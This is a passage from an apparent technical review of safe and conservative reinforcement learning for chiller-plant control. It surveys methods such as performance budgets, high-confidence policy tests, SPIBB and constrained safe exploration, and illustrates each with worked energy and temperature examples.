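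Output blending introduces a new policy gradually. If the old policy outputs 7.0 °C and the new one 8.0 °C, giving the new policy a 10% share results in 7.1 °C, and engineers can raise that share over several weeks. Blending only works where an intermediate action makes sense, so it doesn't suit decisions such as whether to run one chiller or two.

Blending also makes it hard to tell whether the new policy is better. A change of 0.1 °C saves 1 kW, while the plant's day-to-day variation is 15 kW, so the measured saving would take 900 days to reach twice its standard error, even with a precisely known baseline. Running the new policy at full strength on one day in ten gives it the same average share but saves 10 kW on those days, so nine such days would be enough, or 90 days in all. This is closer to Kakade and Langford's mixture, except that the policy is chosen for a whole day instead of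 for each decision. However, the hottest room loses 0.5 °C of its margin on those days instead of 0.05 °C.

### Experiments with adaptive limits

Researchers disagree about whether to keep a constraint during fine-tuning. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains its policy offline with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, then drops the penalty online because it may hinder adaptation. Cho and colleagues start fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards the offline policy and reduce it linearly to zero. In their comparison, this worked better than keeping the penalty fixed or leaving it out.

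The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, with five repetitions and 400,000 online steps each, and did not reuse the offline data. Early failure was measured as the drop from the initial success rate to the lowest one in the first 100,000 steps. The method substantially reduced this drop and had the best average final success rate of the methods compared.

Constraining the critic was less reliable. When Cho and colleagues penalised it for moving away from its pretrained version, it changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. Collecting data with the unchanged policy before training, as WSRL does, did not reliably prevent the collapse either. The example plant's 52-day warm-up is still useful as a baseline, but it should not be the only protection.

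The method helped most when the pretrained policy already behaved well, which fits Li and colleagues' advice to stay close to a policy that is better than its data. The method's schedule is harder to transfer to a plant, because the example plant would take more than 11 years to make 400,000 decisions and because nothing prevents the cumulative drift described above once the penalty reaches zero.

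Dong and colleagues keep a limit throughout training but adjust how strongly it is enforced. They fine-tune flow policies, which turn random noise into an action over several small steps. Their algorithm measures the KL divergence from the pretrained policy over the whole sequence of steps. It strengthens the constraint when the divergence exceeds a set budget and relaxes it when the divergence is below that budget. Because the divergence is always measured from the same pretrained policy, the budget applies to the accumulated change from all updates.

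In a simulation of a robot arm handling a can, two versions of an earlier method with a fixed setting fell from over 80% success to almost zero, while the adaptive method remained stable. Across 50 other simulated tasks, the adaptive method succeeded 68% of the time after offline training, compared with 46% for the best alternative. These results precede any online learning, so they do not measure protection on a live system. The best budget also varied by type of task, and a plant owner cannot test several on the plant.

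Dong and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that small critic errors can grow exponentially into large policy errors. The experiment is better evidence of the danger than their theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the policy error. That limit is also loose, since combining their own KL bound with Pinsker's inequality gives one that grows only with the square root of the critic's error.

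For the example plant, a band of 0.5 °C around the approved 7.0 °C policy lets the controller try 7.5 °C. Within the band, the hottest room can lose at most 0.25 °C of its usual margin, or 0.4 °C on the worst afternoons. If 8.0 °C were best, engineers would have to approve a new reference before the controller could use it. Staying at 7.5 °C until then would forgo savings of 5 kW, or $12 a day.

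## Keeping performance no worse than the existing controller

Plant owners usually want a guarantee that learning will not leave them worse off than the existing controller would have. Limiting how far a policy may move does not ensure this. Researchers call learning under this requirement conservative exploration, and their methods differ mainly in what they guarantee.

### What a learner can promise

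| Promise | In the example plant | Can a learner keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| No worse at every step | no decision ever uses more power than 6.0 °C would have used | No |
| Within a tolerance in every episode | each day's expected energy use is at most 2% higher | With high probability, if every day starts from the same conditions |
| Within a tolerance in total | expected energy use since the start is at most 2% higher | With high probability |
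| Tested before deployment | a policy takes control only if records show with 95% confidence that it uses no more energy | Yes, if the records cover its actions |

An episode is a run with a clear start and end, such as a batch in a chemical reactor.

The strictest promise is impossible to keep if it refers to measured results, because even the best policy can have bad luck (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*). The example plant's existing controller uses more power than its own average on about half of all days. With a day-to-day variation of 15 kW, it would still exceed a limit set 2%, or 10 kW, above that average on about one day in four.

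Most conservative methods therefore limit expected energy use, which averages out the noise. The remaining obstacle is exploration, because a learner with no tolerance for increased power use can never try 7.5 °C if it might use more power than 6.0 °C.

Allowing a tolerance makes some stricter guarantees possible. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) limits the measured total, but it assumes that the existing option always gives the same known reward, which is not true of any chiller plant. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) limits the expected loss in every round while learning several related tasks together. A learner can meet this per-round limit by staying close to the existing action at first. If engineers know that a one-degree change in setpoint can never change the example plant's power by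 more than 25 kW, any setpoint within 0.4 °C of 6.0 °C keeps the expected loss within 10 kW.

### The performance budget

A limit on the total gives a learner more freedom, because it can save up for a trial. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked this out for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and its choice does not affect later rounds. They require that at every time $t$

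$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the expected reward of the option used in round $s$, $\mu_0$ that of the existing option, and $\alpha$ the tolerance.

For a plant, the tolerance has to apply to energy use. The existing controller's saving is zero by definition, and 2% of zero would allow nothing. If $c_0$ is the existing controller's daily energy use and $e_s$ the extra energy used on day $s$, the condition becomes

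$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} e_s \ \le\ \alpha\,c_0\,t$$

The example plant uses 12,000 kWh a day under the existing controller, so a 2% tolerance adds 240 kWh to the budget each day, worth $24.

Nobody knows the extra energy that an untried candidate will use, so the rule assumes its worst plausible value, $w$. If the candidate has already run on $n$ days, it may run again on day $t$ only if

$$(n+1)\,w \ \le\ \alpha\,c_0\,t$$

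Suppose the candidate might use 10% more energy than the existing controller, an extra 1,200 kWh a day. The existing controller runs for four days and builds up a budget of 960 kWh. Day five adds another 240 kWh, which brings the budget to 1,200 kWh, so the candidate can run that day. If engineers learned nothing from the trial, the candidate could run again on day ten and every fifth day after that.

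Wu and colleagues compare this rule with a simpler one that builds the whole budget before any exploration starts. Under the simpler rule, the example plant would have to run its existing controller for 120 days before a 30-day campaign with the same candidate. They judge both rules by regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best option from the start. The simpler rule multiplies the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, while their rule only adds to it a term that grows slowly with time and doubles if the tolerance is halved. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid about this much added regret in the worst case.

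The tests were small simulations with five options, in which the existing option earned 0.5 on average, the best earned 0.6 and the other three earned 0.4. With a tolerance of 10%, the cautious algorithm eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted one. A version that also had to learn the existing option's average reward did only slightly worse.

### After the first trial

The balance after day five depends on how much energy the candidate really used. If one day were enough to reveal this exactly, the rule would allow the following:

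| Candidate's real use | Balance after day five | How often it may run from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 2% less | 1,440 kWh | every day |
| 1% more | 1,080 kWh | every day |
| 5% more | 600 kWh | two days in five |
| 10% more | 0 kWh | one day in five |

The rule only limits how much worse than the existing controller a candidate may perform. A candidate that uses 1% more energy may run every day without breaking the rule, but an owner who wants savings would drop that candidate.

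One day is not enough to judge the candidate, because the ordinary variation of 15 kW amounts to 360 kWh a day. If the candidate saves 10 kW on its first day, the worst plausible result, allowing two standard errors (30 kW), is still 20 kW more than the existing controller, or 480 kWh a day. Two days at that rate would use 960 kWh of the 1,440 kWh budget on day six, so the candidate can run again. If the average saving stays at 10 kW, the worst plausible result falls below the 10 kW tolerance after three days of running, and the candidate can then run every day. It reaches the existing controller's level after nine days.

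An unlucky first day delays the candidate's next run. If the meter shows 5 kW more than the existing controller's average, the candidate could plausibly be using as much as 35 kW more, or 840 kWh a day. The existing controller then runs on day six, and the candidate returns on day seven. Repeating the check every day raises the chance that at least one result is misleading, so Wu and colleagues use wider intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

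Wide intervals can make the rule much more cautious than the performance guarantee requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that knew each option's true average reward. It lost almost no reward compared with an unrestricted algorithm, while the ordinary cautious version lost far more, so most of that loss came from imprecise estimates.

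The improved algorithm tightens the estimates by using the rewards already received. Suppose five different candidates have each run for one day in the example plant. Wu and colleagues' rule allows for an error of 720 kWh in each, or 3,600 kWh in all. The errors partly cancel in the metered total, so an allowance of about 1,610 kWh is enough. When the preferred candidate is too risky, the improved algorithm can also run another candidate that the budget covers, instead of always returning to the existing controller.

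The owner can also agree to check the total only at set times. With a weekly check, the example plant has an allowance of 1,680 kWh by Sunday night. The candidate could run on the first Monday if the existing controller ran for the rest of the week. Less frequent checks reduce the performance lost to caution but allow larger temporary losses.

### Control with lasting effects

In a bandit problem, returning to the existing option immediately restores the budget, but in a building this can take longer. If the candidate lets the building warm up, the existing controller has to remove the extra heat and uses more energy the next day than it otherwise would have. If cooling the building down takes 300 kWh, the first trial could require 1,500 kWh instead of 1,200, and it would have to wait until day seven.

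Garcelon and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, CUCRL2, includes such costs. It builds a model of the system from data, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate, and uses the least favourable model in that range to judge a policy. If the policy runs for $T$ steps, the method credits it with at least

$$T\,\underline{g} - \operatorname{sp}(h)$$

where $\underline{g}$ is a pessimistic estimate of its long-run average reward per step, and $\operatorname{sp}(h)$ covers the most that an unfavourable starting state can cost. Every switch between policies therefore reduces the budget. The method also has to reserve enough budget for the whole time that a new policy will run, which it limits to one step more than the previous run.

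Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total reward never falls below the agreed fraction of the existing policy's. Regret grows in proportion to the square root of time, the same rate as without the constraint. But the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, and its bound gets worse when some policies take a long time to do so. For example, a chiller policy that never lets the building get warm would take a long time to reach the hot states.

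The experiments tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items, where the existing ordering policy earned 0.565 per step and the best possible one 0.603. Each test lasted 70,000 steps and was repeated 100 times. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, while the unrestricted method often did, especially with a tight tolerance. In the example plant, 70,000 decisions would take two years. The plant's temperatures, weather and load also cannot be listed in a small table of states.

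A constraint on total reward also allows a very bad day if earlier days did well enough to offset it. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold. Its algorithm, StepMix, starts each episode with the existing policy and switches to the new one partway through, at the earliest step for which a pessimistic estimate of the whole episode's reward meets the threshold.

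If each day at the example plant is one episode and the candidate might use 50 kW more than the existing controller at any hour, each of its 15-minute decisions could add 12.5 kWh. The daily tolerance of 240 kWh then covers 19.2 decisions, so the existing controller runs until 19:15 and the candidate makes the last 19 decisions of the day. StepMix would use the remaining 2.5 kWh by also giving the candidate a 20% chance of making the 19:00 decision. The candidate can start on the first day, but it runs only in the evening, so the data don't show how it performs on hot afternoons.

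A second algorithm in the same paper, EpsMix, chooses one policy at random for the whole episode. In this example it would run the candidate on a random 20% of days. The candidate would then run on some afternoons, but each of those days could use an extra 1,200 kWh. The guarantee holds only on average over the random choice, which may not satisfy an owner with a daily limit.

Li, Huang and colleagues prove that StepMix meets the threshold in every episode with high probability, and that its regret grows at nearly the best possible rate. When the tolerated loss is small, the added regret is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that loss, so halving the tolerance can quadruple the added regret. In ten simulated trials with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms reached the best policy without breaking the constraint, while an unrestricted algorithm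 broke it early on.

These episodes all start from the same state. A batch reactor may come close to this after cleaning and refilling, but an office building starts each day with heat left over from the day before. If the candidate warms the rooms every evening, the existing controller has to deal with the extra heat every morning, and a limit applied to each day separately may not account for this carryover.

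### Testing a policy on old data

CUCRL2 and StepMix need a model of how every action changes the state, which is hard to learn for a large plant. Importance sampling avoids this by estimating a new policy's performance from records of another policy. It gives each recorded episode the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

so that episodes count for more if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions. The average of the weighted rewards is then an unbiased estimate, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might.

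The example plant's existing controller fails this condition. It always holds 6.0 °C, so evaluating a policy that holds 7.0 °C would give every recorded day a weight of zero. Even with a policy that varies its setpoint, weights can become extreme over long episodes. A day with 96 recorded decisions gets a weight of 108 if the new policy is 5% more likely to make each one, and 0.007 if it is 5% less likely, so a few days can determine the whole estimate.

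*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses importance sampling to check the cumulative promise. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, caps very large weights and subtracts an allowance for error from each estimate. The new policy runs for an episode if the estimated total for all policies so far, including the new one, is above the agreed fraction of the existing policy's total. Otherwise the existing policy runs. The paper proves that the promise holds throughout with high probability, provided the policies overlap enough for records from one to help evaluate another.

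On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, COPTIMIST stayed within the permitted performance loss and learned almost as well as an unrestricted version. However, the tolerance was 50%, which would permit another 250 kW in the example plant. The theoretical error allowances were so large that learning would have taken more than 5,000 episodes. Daoudi and colleagues capped them for the experiment, so the theorem's guarantee does not fully cover the successful run.

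For neural network policies, a critic trained on the records replaces importance sampling and predicts the new policy's total reward. An ensemble of critics, each trained on a random subset of the data, is used to estimate the error. On two simulated robots with a tolerance of 20%, the learner stayed above the limit most of the time, but it needed an extra safety margin because the critics overestimated rewards. Each result comes from only three runs, and no theorem supports the ensemble's error estimates.

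The conservative robot learners also reached good performance faster than the unrestricted ones. Daoudi and colleagues attribute this to useful data from the existing policies, which had already learned part of the task. A plant whose existing controller has held one setpoint for years would not get the same benefit.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, apply the test before a new policy takes control. They use a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose one candidate policy and save the rest to test it. The candidate replaces the current policy only if a 95% lower bound on its performance is at least the performance the user requires. Otherwise the method reports that it found no solution.

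The split prevents the search from choosing a candidate that merely looks good on the test data. If engineers tested 20 poor candidates on the same records, each with a 5% risk of passing by mistake, the chance of at least one passing could be far higher than 5%.

How much data the method needs depends on how it calculates the lower bound. On Mountain Car, a bound with no assumption about the shape of the data needed 900 episodes to find an improvement. This fell to 400 when the method also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the records, needed as few as 50, but its 95% confidence is only approximate. If each episode were a day, collecting this data would take about two and a half years, 13 months and seven weeks, respectively.

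The tests approved a bad policy less often than the permitted 5%. The error rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero in the other two case studies, one of which used a large company's advertising data.

The risk of approving a bad policy accumulates over repeated updates. The original paper bounds the probability of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ updates at $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk in each test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to $k\delta$. At 5% per test, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk below 5% over a year of weekly updates, each test would need a risk of about 0.1%, which requires more data to approve the same improvement.

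### Keeping the existing policy where data are scarce

If the records contain too little data on a candidate's actions in rare conditions, a whole-policy test can reject it even when it is good in common ones. SPIBB, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), instead counts how often each combination of state and action appears in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old one did in that state. It can distribute the remaining probability among the well-recorded actions.

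Suppose that the example plant's current policy has varied its setpoint in mild weather, and that the threshold is 10 records.

| Setpoint | Records | Share under current policy | Estimated saving | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 °C | 450 | 90% | 0 kW | 0% |
| 6.5 °C | 45 | 9% | 5 kW | 99% |
| 7.0 °C | 5 | 1% | 12 kW | 1% |

The estimate for 7.0 °C is the highest, but it comes from only five records, so that setpoint keeps its 1% share. The new policy gives the other 99% to 6.5 °C, the better of the two well-recorded setpoints. A second version of SPIBB would let the share for 7.0 °C fall if its estimate were poor, but not rise. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) notes that this second version did better in experiments, although only the stricter first version has a safety proof.

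By the theorem, the new policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the old one. A higher threshold makes the possible loss smaller but leaves less room for improvement. If the example plant has records only at 6.0 °C, no other setpoint reaches the threshold, and SPIBB returns the existing controller unchanged. This avoids an ordinary critic's false predictions of savings, but someone still has to collect data at other setpoints.

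Counting decisions can give too much confidence on a plant. The 45 records at 6.5 °C cover about 11 hours and could all come from one day, with one day's weather. Ten separate days would be a better threshold than ten decisions, but the estimated saving would still have a standard error of almost 5 kW, as large as the saving. Continuous measurements also have to be grouped before counting, since the same combination of temperatures and load may never occur twice.

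SPIBB requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. These are easy to obtain when the existing controller is a program, but harder when operators have been choosing the settings. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates those probabilities from the recorded choices and proves similar safety bounds for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

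### Changing weather, drift and comfort

All these methods compare the learner with an existing controller that is not running at the same time. For the example plant, engineers must estimate how much energy running at 6.0 °C would have used in today's weather. The improved bandit rule allows the existing controller's performance to vary from round to round, but assumes the learner knows that controller's total so far. If the weather model overestimates energy use at 6.0 °C by 2%, it adds a false 240 kWh to the budget every day and doubles the real tolerance.

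Drift can make the learner look worse or better than it is. If fouling of the heat exchangers raises power use by 25 kW at every setpoint and the comparison still uses the old figure of 500 kW, an extra 600 kWh a day is wrongly attributed to the learner. That would soon stop all exploration. If the comparison figure dates from before a cleaning, the savings from the cleaning are wrongly attributed to the learner. Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilities are only approximate when the system changes, because the test uses past data to predict future performance.

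Running the existing controller one day a week, on a rotating weekday, keeps the comparison current. If the learned policy normally saves 240 kWh a day, this costs $24 a week in lost savings. That is small compared with a 2% error in the budget, but testing only one day a week will reveal a 2% drift slowly.

A cumulative budget also lets past energy savings offset a later failure. If a policy saves 240 kWh a day for 100 days, it builds up a balance of 48,000 kWh, counting the tolerance. A bad update that uses 1,200 kWh extra a day could then run for 50 days before total energy use exceeded the guaranteed limit. Engineers can prevent this by capping the balance. With a cap of 1,200 kWh, the existing controller would take over after one such day, provided the budget counts metered energy promptly.

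The energy budget does not protect comfort. Holding 9.0 °C saves 30 kW, which adds to the balance but leaves the hottest room no margin. Limits on temperature and equipment therefore have to apply separately, however much energy has been saved.

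## Exploring without breaching constraints

A controller has to try 8.0 °C to measure what it would save. It must keep the hottest room below 24.0 °C during the trial, but the model guiding it is least reliable where data are missing.

### What records from a fixed routine leave out

The existing controller's records all come from 6.0 °C, so they are as consistent with an effect of +10 kW per degree as with the true effect of −10 kW per degree.

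Records from a rule that varies the setpoint can be misleading. If the existing controller lowered the setpoint to 5.5 °C on hot days, the weather would add 50 kW and the colder water only 5 kW. A model with no weather data would attribute all 55 kW to the setpoint.

The predictions of BCOOLER's early models did not depend on the actions, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by changing only the action inputs. They first cut the measurements supplied to the models from 176 to 50, which made it harder to predict energy use from the state alone. They accepted that this sometimes increased the prediction error. Later, they dropped the old controller's records altogether.

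### Optimism about reward, pessimism about constraints

If the critic overestimates an action's saving, the controller tries the action and the power meter readings correct the estimate, but the controller may never try an action whose saving the critic underestimates. A controller that is meant to learn should therefore use the optimistic end of the uncertainty range when estimating an action's reward.

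The controller should judge constraints by the pessimistic end of the predicted range, because an optimistic error would show up only when a room overheats. As data accumulate, the ranges for performance and constraints both narrow, so more actions pass the constraint check and fewer look attractive merely because they are untried.

BCOOLER applied this principle at each decision in four steps:

1. It sampled candidate actions that satisfied the fixed constraints on actions.
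2. An ensemble of ten networks predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements for each candidate. The average gave the prediction $\mu$, and the standard deviation between networks gave the uncertainty $\sigma$.
3. It discarded every candidate for which $\mu + k\sigma$ exceeded a limit on a measurement, where $k$ is a fixed multiplier. For a lower limit, the uncertainty counts in the other direction.
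4. On 95% of decisions it chose the remaining candidate with the lowest $\mu + k\sigma$ for energy. On the other 5% it scored candidates by $\mu - k\sigma$ and drew one at random, with better scores more likely.

The example below uses $k = 2$ on an ordinary day. The move limit would still spread any change over several decisions.

| Setpoint | Hottest room | Room at $\mu + 2\sigma$ | Power | Cautious score | Exploratory score |
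|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 °C | 23.0 ± 0.2 °C | 23.4 °C | 490 ± 3 kW | 496 kW | 484 kW |
| 7.5 °C | 23.25 ± 0.3 °C | 23.85 °C | 485 ± 8 kW | 501 kW | 469 kW |
| 8.0 °C | 23.5 ± 0.4 °C | 24.3 °C | not considered | – | – |

The rule excludes the 8.0 °C setpoint, although the temperature predicted for it is half a degree below the limit. Of the other two, 7.0 °C has the lower cautious score and 7.5 °C has the lower exploratory score, so the controller normally runs at 7.0 °C and occasionally tries 7.5 °C.

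Luo and colleagues used a multiplier of 1. In the example, that would admit 8.0 °C, which would have an upper estimate of 23.9 °C, and 7.0 and 7.5 °C would tie at 493 kW. If prediction errors are normally distributed and $\sigma$ is accurate, the real temperature exceeds the upper estimate 16% of the time with a multiplier of 1 and 2.3% with a multiplier of 2.

For the random draw in the last step, BCOOLER gave each candidate a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, where the score is the negative of the exploratory figure and the setting $\beta$ was 0.01. If the scores are in kW, 7.5 °C would have a 54% chance and 7.0 °C a 46% chance. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 would give 7.5 °C a 99% chance.

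BCOOLER predicted its constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes, which would be too short for the example plant. The plant has a dead time of 60 minutes, so a 15-minute prediction would show no warming from any setpoint, and a setpoint of 9.0 °C would pass the constraint check. The prediction has to cover the dead time and the temperature rise that follows it.

BCOOLER also explored one step at a time. In the example plant, exploring on 5% of decisions would mean about five scattered 15-minute periods a day, and the heat stored in the building would dampen most of their effect on room temperature. Holding each exploratory setpoint for several hours allows fewer trials but changes the temperature enough for engineers to measure.

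### Growing a set of safe settings

BCOOLER relied on its ensemble to judge untried actions. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, also uses a bound on how quickly the constrained quantity can change. It first measures settings known to be safe, then adds any neighbour that would be safe even if the quantity rose as fast as the bound allows.

Suppose engineers are certain that raising the setpoint by one degree warms the hottest room by at most 0.8 °C, and that each measurement of the room's typical temperature has an uncertainty of 0.2 °C.

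| Setpoint tried | Measured room temperature | Upper estimate | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 °C | 22.5 °C | 22.7 °C | 7.6 °C |
| 7.6 °C | 23.3 °C | 23.5 °C | 8.2 °C |
| 8.2 °C | 23.6 °C | 23.8 °C | 8.4 °C |

The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks, and the safe range never extends past 8.6 °C, where the upper estimate reaches the limit. The calculation depends on the assumed 0.8 °C. If the hottest room's cooling valve were already fully open at 7.0 °C, each further degree might warm the room by 2 °C, and the first extension, to 7.6 °C, would bring it to 24.2 °C.

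Maximising the saving alone may not enlarge the safe range. A controller that finds a good setpoint well inside the range may never test the edge, even if a better setpoint lies just beyond it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats expansion as a goal in its own right. According to the paper, methods like SafeOpt have worked on real equipment, but only for policies with a few parameters, such as PID controllers. That covers a single water temperature but not a neural network with thousands of weights.

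### Guarantees when actions have lasting effects

Theorists usually study this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each episode has a reward and a cost, and the expected cost must stay below a limit. In the example plant, the cost can again be the number of decisions in a day at which the hottest room is above 24.0 °C.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, adjust the estimated reward $\hat r$ and cost $\hat c$ of each action according to how often the learner has tried it:

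$$\bar r = \hat r + \alpha_r\,\beta, \qquad \bar c = \hat c + (1 + HS)\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the action has already been tried in that state at that step of the episode, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states, and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. The factor $\alpha_r$ makes the reward bonus large enough to offset the caution about cost. Both adjustments halve when $N$ quadruples.

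OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, needs a policy that engineers already know has an expected cost strictly below the limit. It runs that policy until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and that regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

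If a safe policy exists but nobody knows it, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed amount, however long learning lasts. That total is net, so cool days can cancel out warm ones. There is no reason to accept this weaker guarantee on a plant that already has a working controller.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) tested OptPess-LP and found that its cautious cost estimates outweighed its reward bonus, so it kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the model that predicts the best result among all those that fit the data. It still inflates the cost of rarely tried actions. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$ and keeps the guarantee of no violations.

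Both algorithms were tested on small simulated problems. One had three states and two actions, and another had a media buffer holding up to 20 packets. Neither algorithm broke the constraint in 20 runs of each problem, but DOPE stopped using the safe policy much sooner. An algorithm with optimism and no pessimism learned fastest on the buffer problem but broke the constraint repeatedly.

The constants in these theorems are far too large for a plant. DOPE runs the safe policy for a number of episodes that grows as

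$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(\bar C - \bar C_b)^2}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar C$ the cost limit and $\bar C_b$ the safe policy's cost. Take ten states, nine setpoints, 96 decisions a day, a limit of one warm decision a day and a safe policy that never causes any. Even without constants and logarithms, the formula gives 76 billion days.

The formula still shows why the safe policy needs slack, since halving the gap between its cost and the limit quadruples the waiting time. In both papers, the whole regret bound is also divided by this gap. In StepMix, the method by Li and colleagues that switches policies partway through the day, the constraint only adds a term to the regret bound, but it protects the reward and not a separate limit such as room temperature. StepMix can also extract an approximately safe policy from a large enough set of records, which would help a plant whose operators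 have chosen the settings by hand.

All these guarantees concern expected cost, so a limit of one warm decision a day permits a policy that causes none on 19 days out of 20 and 20 on the other day. A limit that must hold at every moment needs the hard limits and safety systems already described.

### Methods for continuous measurements

ActSafe extends the approach to systems with too many states to list in a table. It learns a model of how the system responds, along with the uncertainty in that model, and works in two stages. In the first, it ignores the reward and runs the policy whose predicted trajectory is most uncertain, choosing only among policies that meet the cost limit under every plausible model. Each run reduces the model's uncertainty, so more policies meet this condition. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts maximising reward within the enlarged set.

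As and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the expected cost limit with high probability and that the final policy is close to the best one the expanding set can reach. They assume a safe starting set, a smooth system response, and calibrated uncertainty, meaning the true response lies within the stated range as often as claimed.

In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe used Gaussian-process models and stayed within the safety limits for all ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model broke the limits. ActSafe ended with a lower reward, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

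For robots that navigate by camera, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. This version had far fewer violations than other methods, but it still had some. The tests also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations carried no penalty. At the example plant's pace, those steps would take 5.7 years.

The first stage is hard to justify on a working plant, because a chiller would spend it seeking information at any energy cost. SOOPER avoids a separate stage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the new policy act only while

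$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ the limit for the episode, and $Q_c$ a pessimistic prediction of the cost if the controller takes this action and then hands over to a safe fallback policy. When the sum reaches $d$, the fallback acts instead.

Suppose the example plant is allowed up to four warm decisions a day, with no discounting. At 15:00 one has occurred, and the model predicts at worst two more if the controller makes one more decision at 7.5 °C and then returns to 6.0 °C. The total is three, so the new policy continues. An hour later two have occurred and the model still predicts at worst two more. The total is now four, so the existing controller takes over. This check accounts for warming that is already on its way, which a check on the current temperature would miss.

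SOOPER explores more boldly inside the learned model than on the plant. A simulated run ends wherever the fallback would have taken over, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's future reward from that point. Training therefore favours policies that outperform the fallback without triggering it. Wendl and colleagues report better safety and performance than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and they also tested SOOPER on physical hardware.

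Their proof requires the fallback to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and its cost from any state to be no higher than the best permitted policy's. An existing controller that has only ever held 6.0 °C in a cool building has not been tested on cooling a warm one.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a random sample of models, and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. The policy maximises reward and changes its planned path only if that path would yield less than a set minimum of information. On a plant, a week of unfamiliar weather could provide that minimum without any deliberate experiment.

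The guarantee holds if at least one sampled model is close to the real system. The number of samples needed for a failure probability of $\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-q)}, \qquad q = e^{-d_x\left(\frac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi\right)}$$

where $q$ is a lower bound on the chance that one sample is close enough, $d_x$ the number of state variables, $B$ a bound on the error of the initial model, and $\phi$ a number that grows as "close" becomes stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one variable needs about 440 samples and three need almost 10 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, in simulation and on robots, but the theorem does not cover those smaller samples.

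### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. BCOOLER's ten networks had the same structure and learned from the same data, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the data. If the data include no hot afternoons, or include readings from a faulty thermometer, all ten can learn the same error.

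Suppose that the training data for every network includes the 8.0 °C setpoint only in mild weather. On a hot afternoon, the networks predict that the hottest room will reach 23.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, but it actually reaches 24.3 °C. With a multiplier of 2, the constraint check gives 23.6 °C and the setpoint passes. It would pass even with a multiplier of 9, which gives 23.95 °C.

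In the extreme case, the models ignore actions. Ten such networks would predict the same room temperature for an action of 9.0 °C as for one of 6.0 °C, with the same small disagreement. The uninformative records described earlier can therefore make both the constraint check and the energy prediction useless.

Engineers can test calibration by comparing predictions with results. If errors are normally distributed, a range of two standard deviations either side of the prediction should contain about 95% of outcomes, so about two of 40 separate exploratory trials should fall outside their ranges. Eight would mean the ranges are too narrow. If the errors were twice as large as predicted, engineers could double $\sigma$. In the worked example, the upper estimate for 7.5 °C would then rise to 24.45 °C, which rules out that setting, while 7.0 °C would still pass at 23.8 °C.

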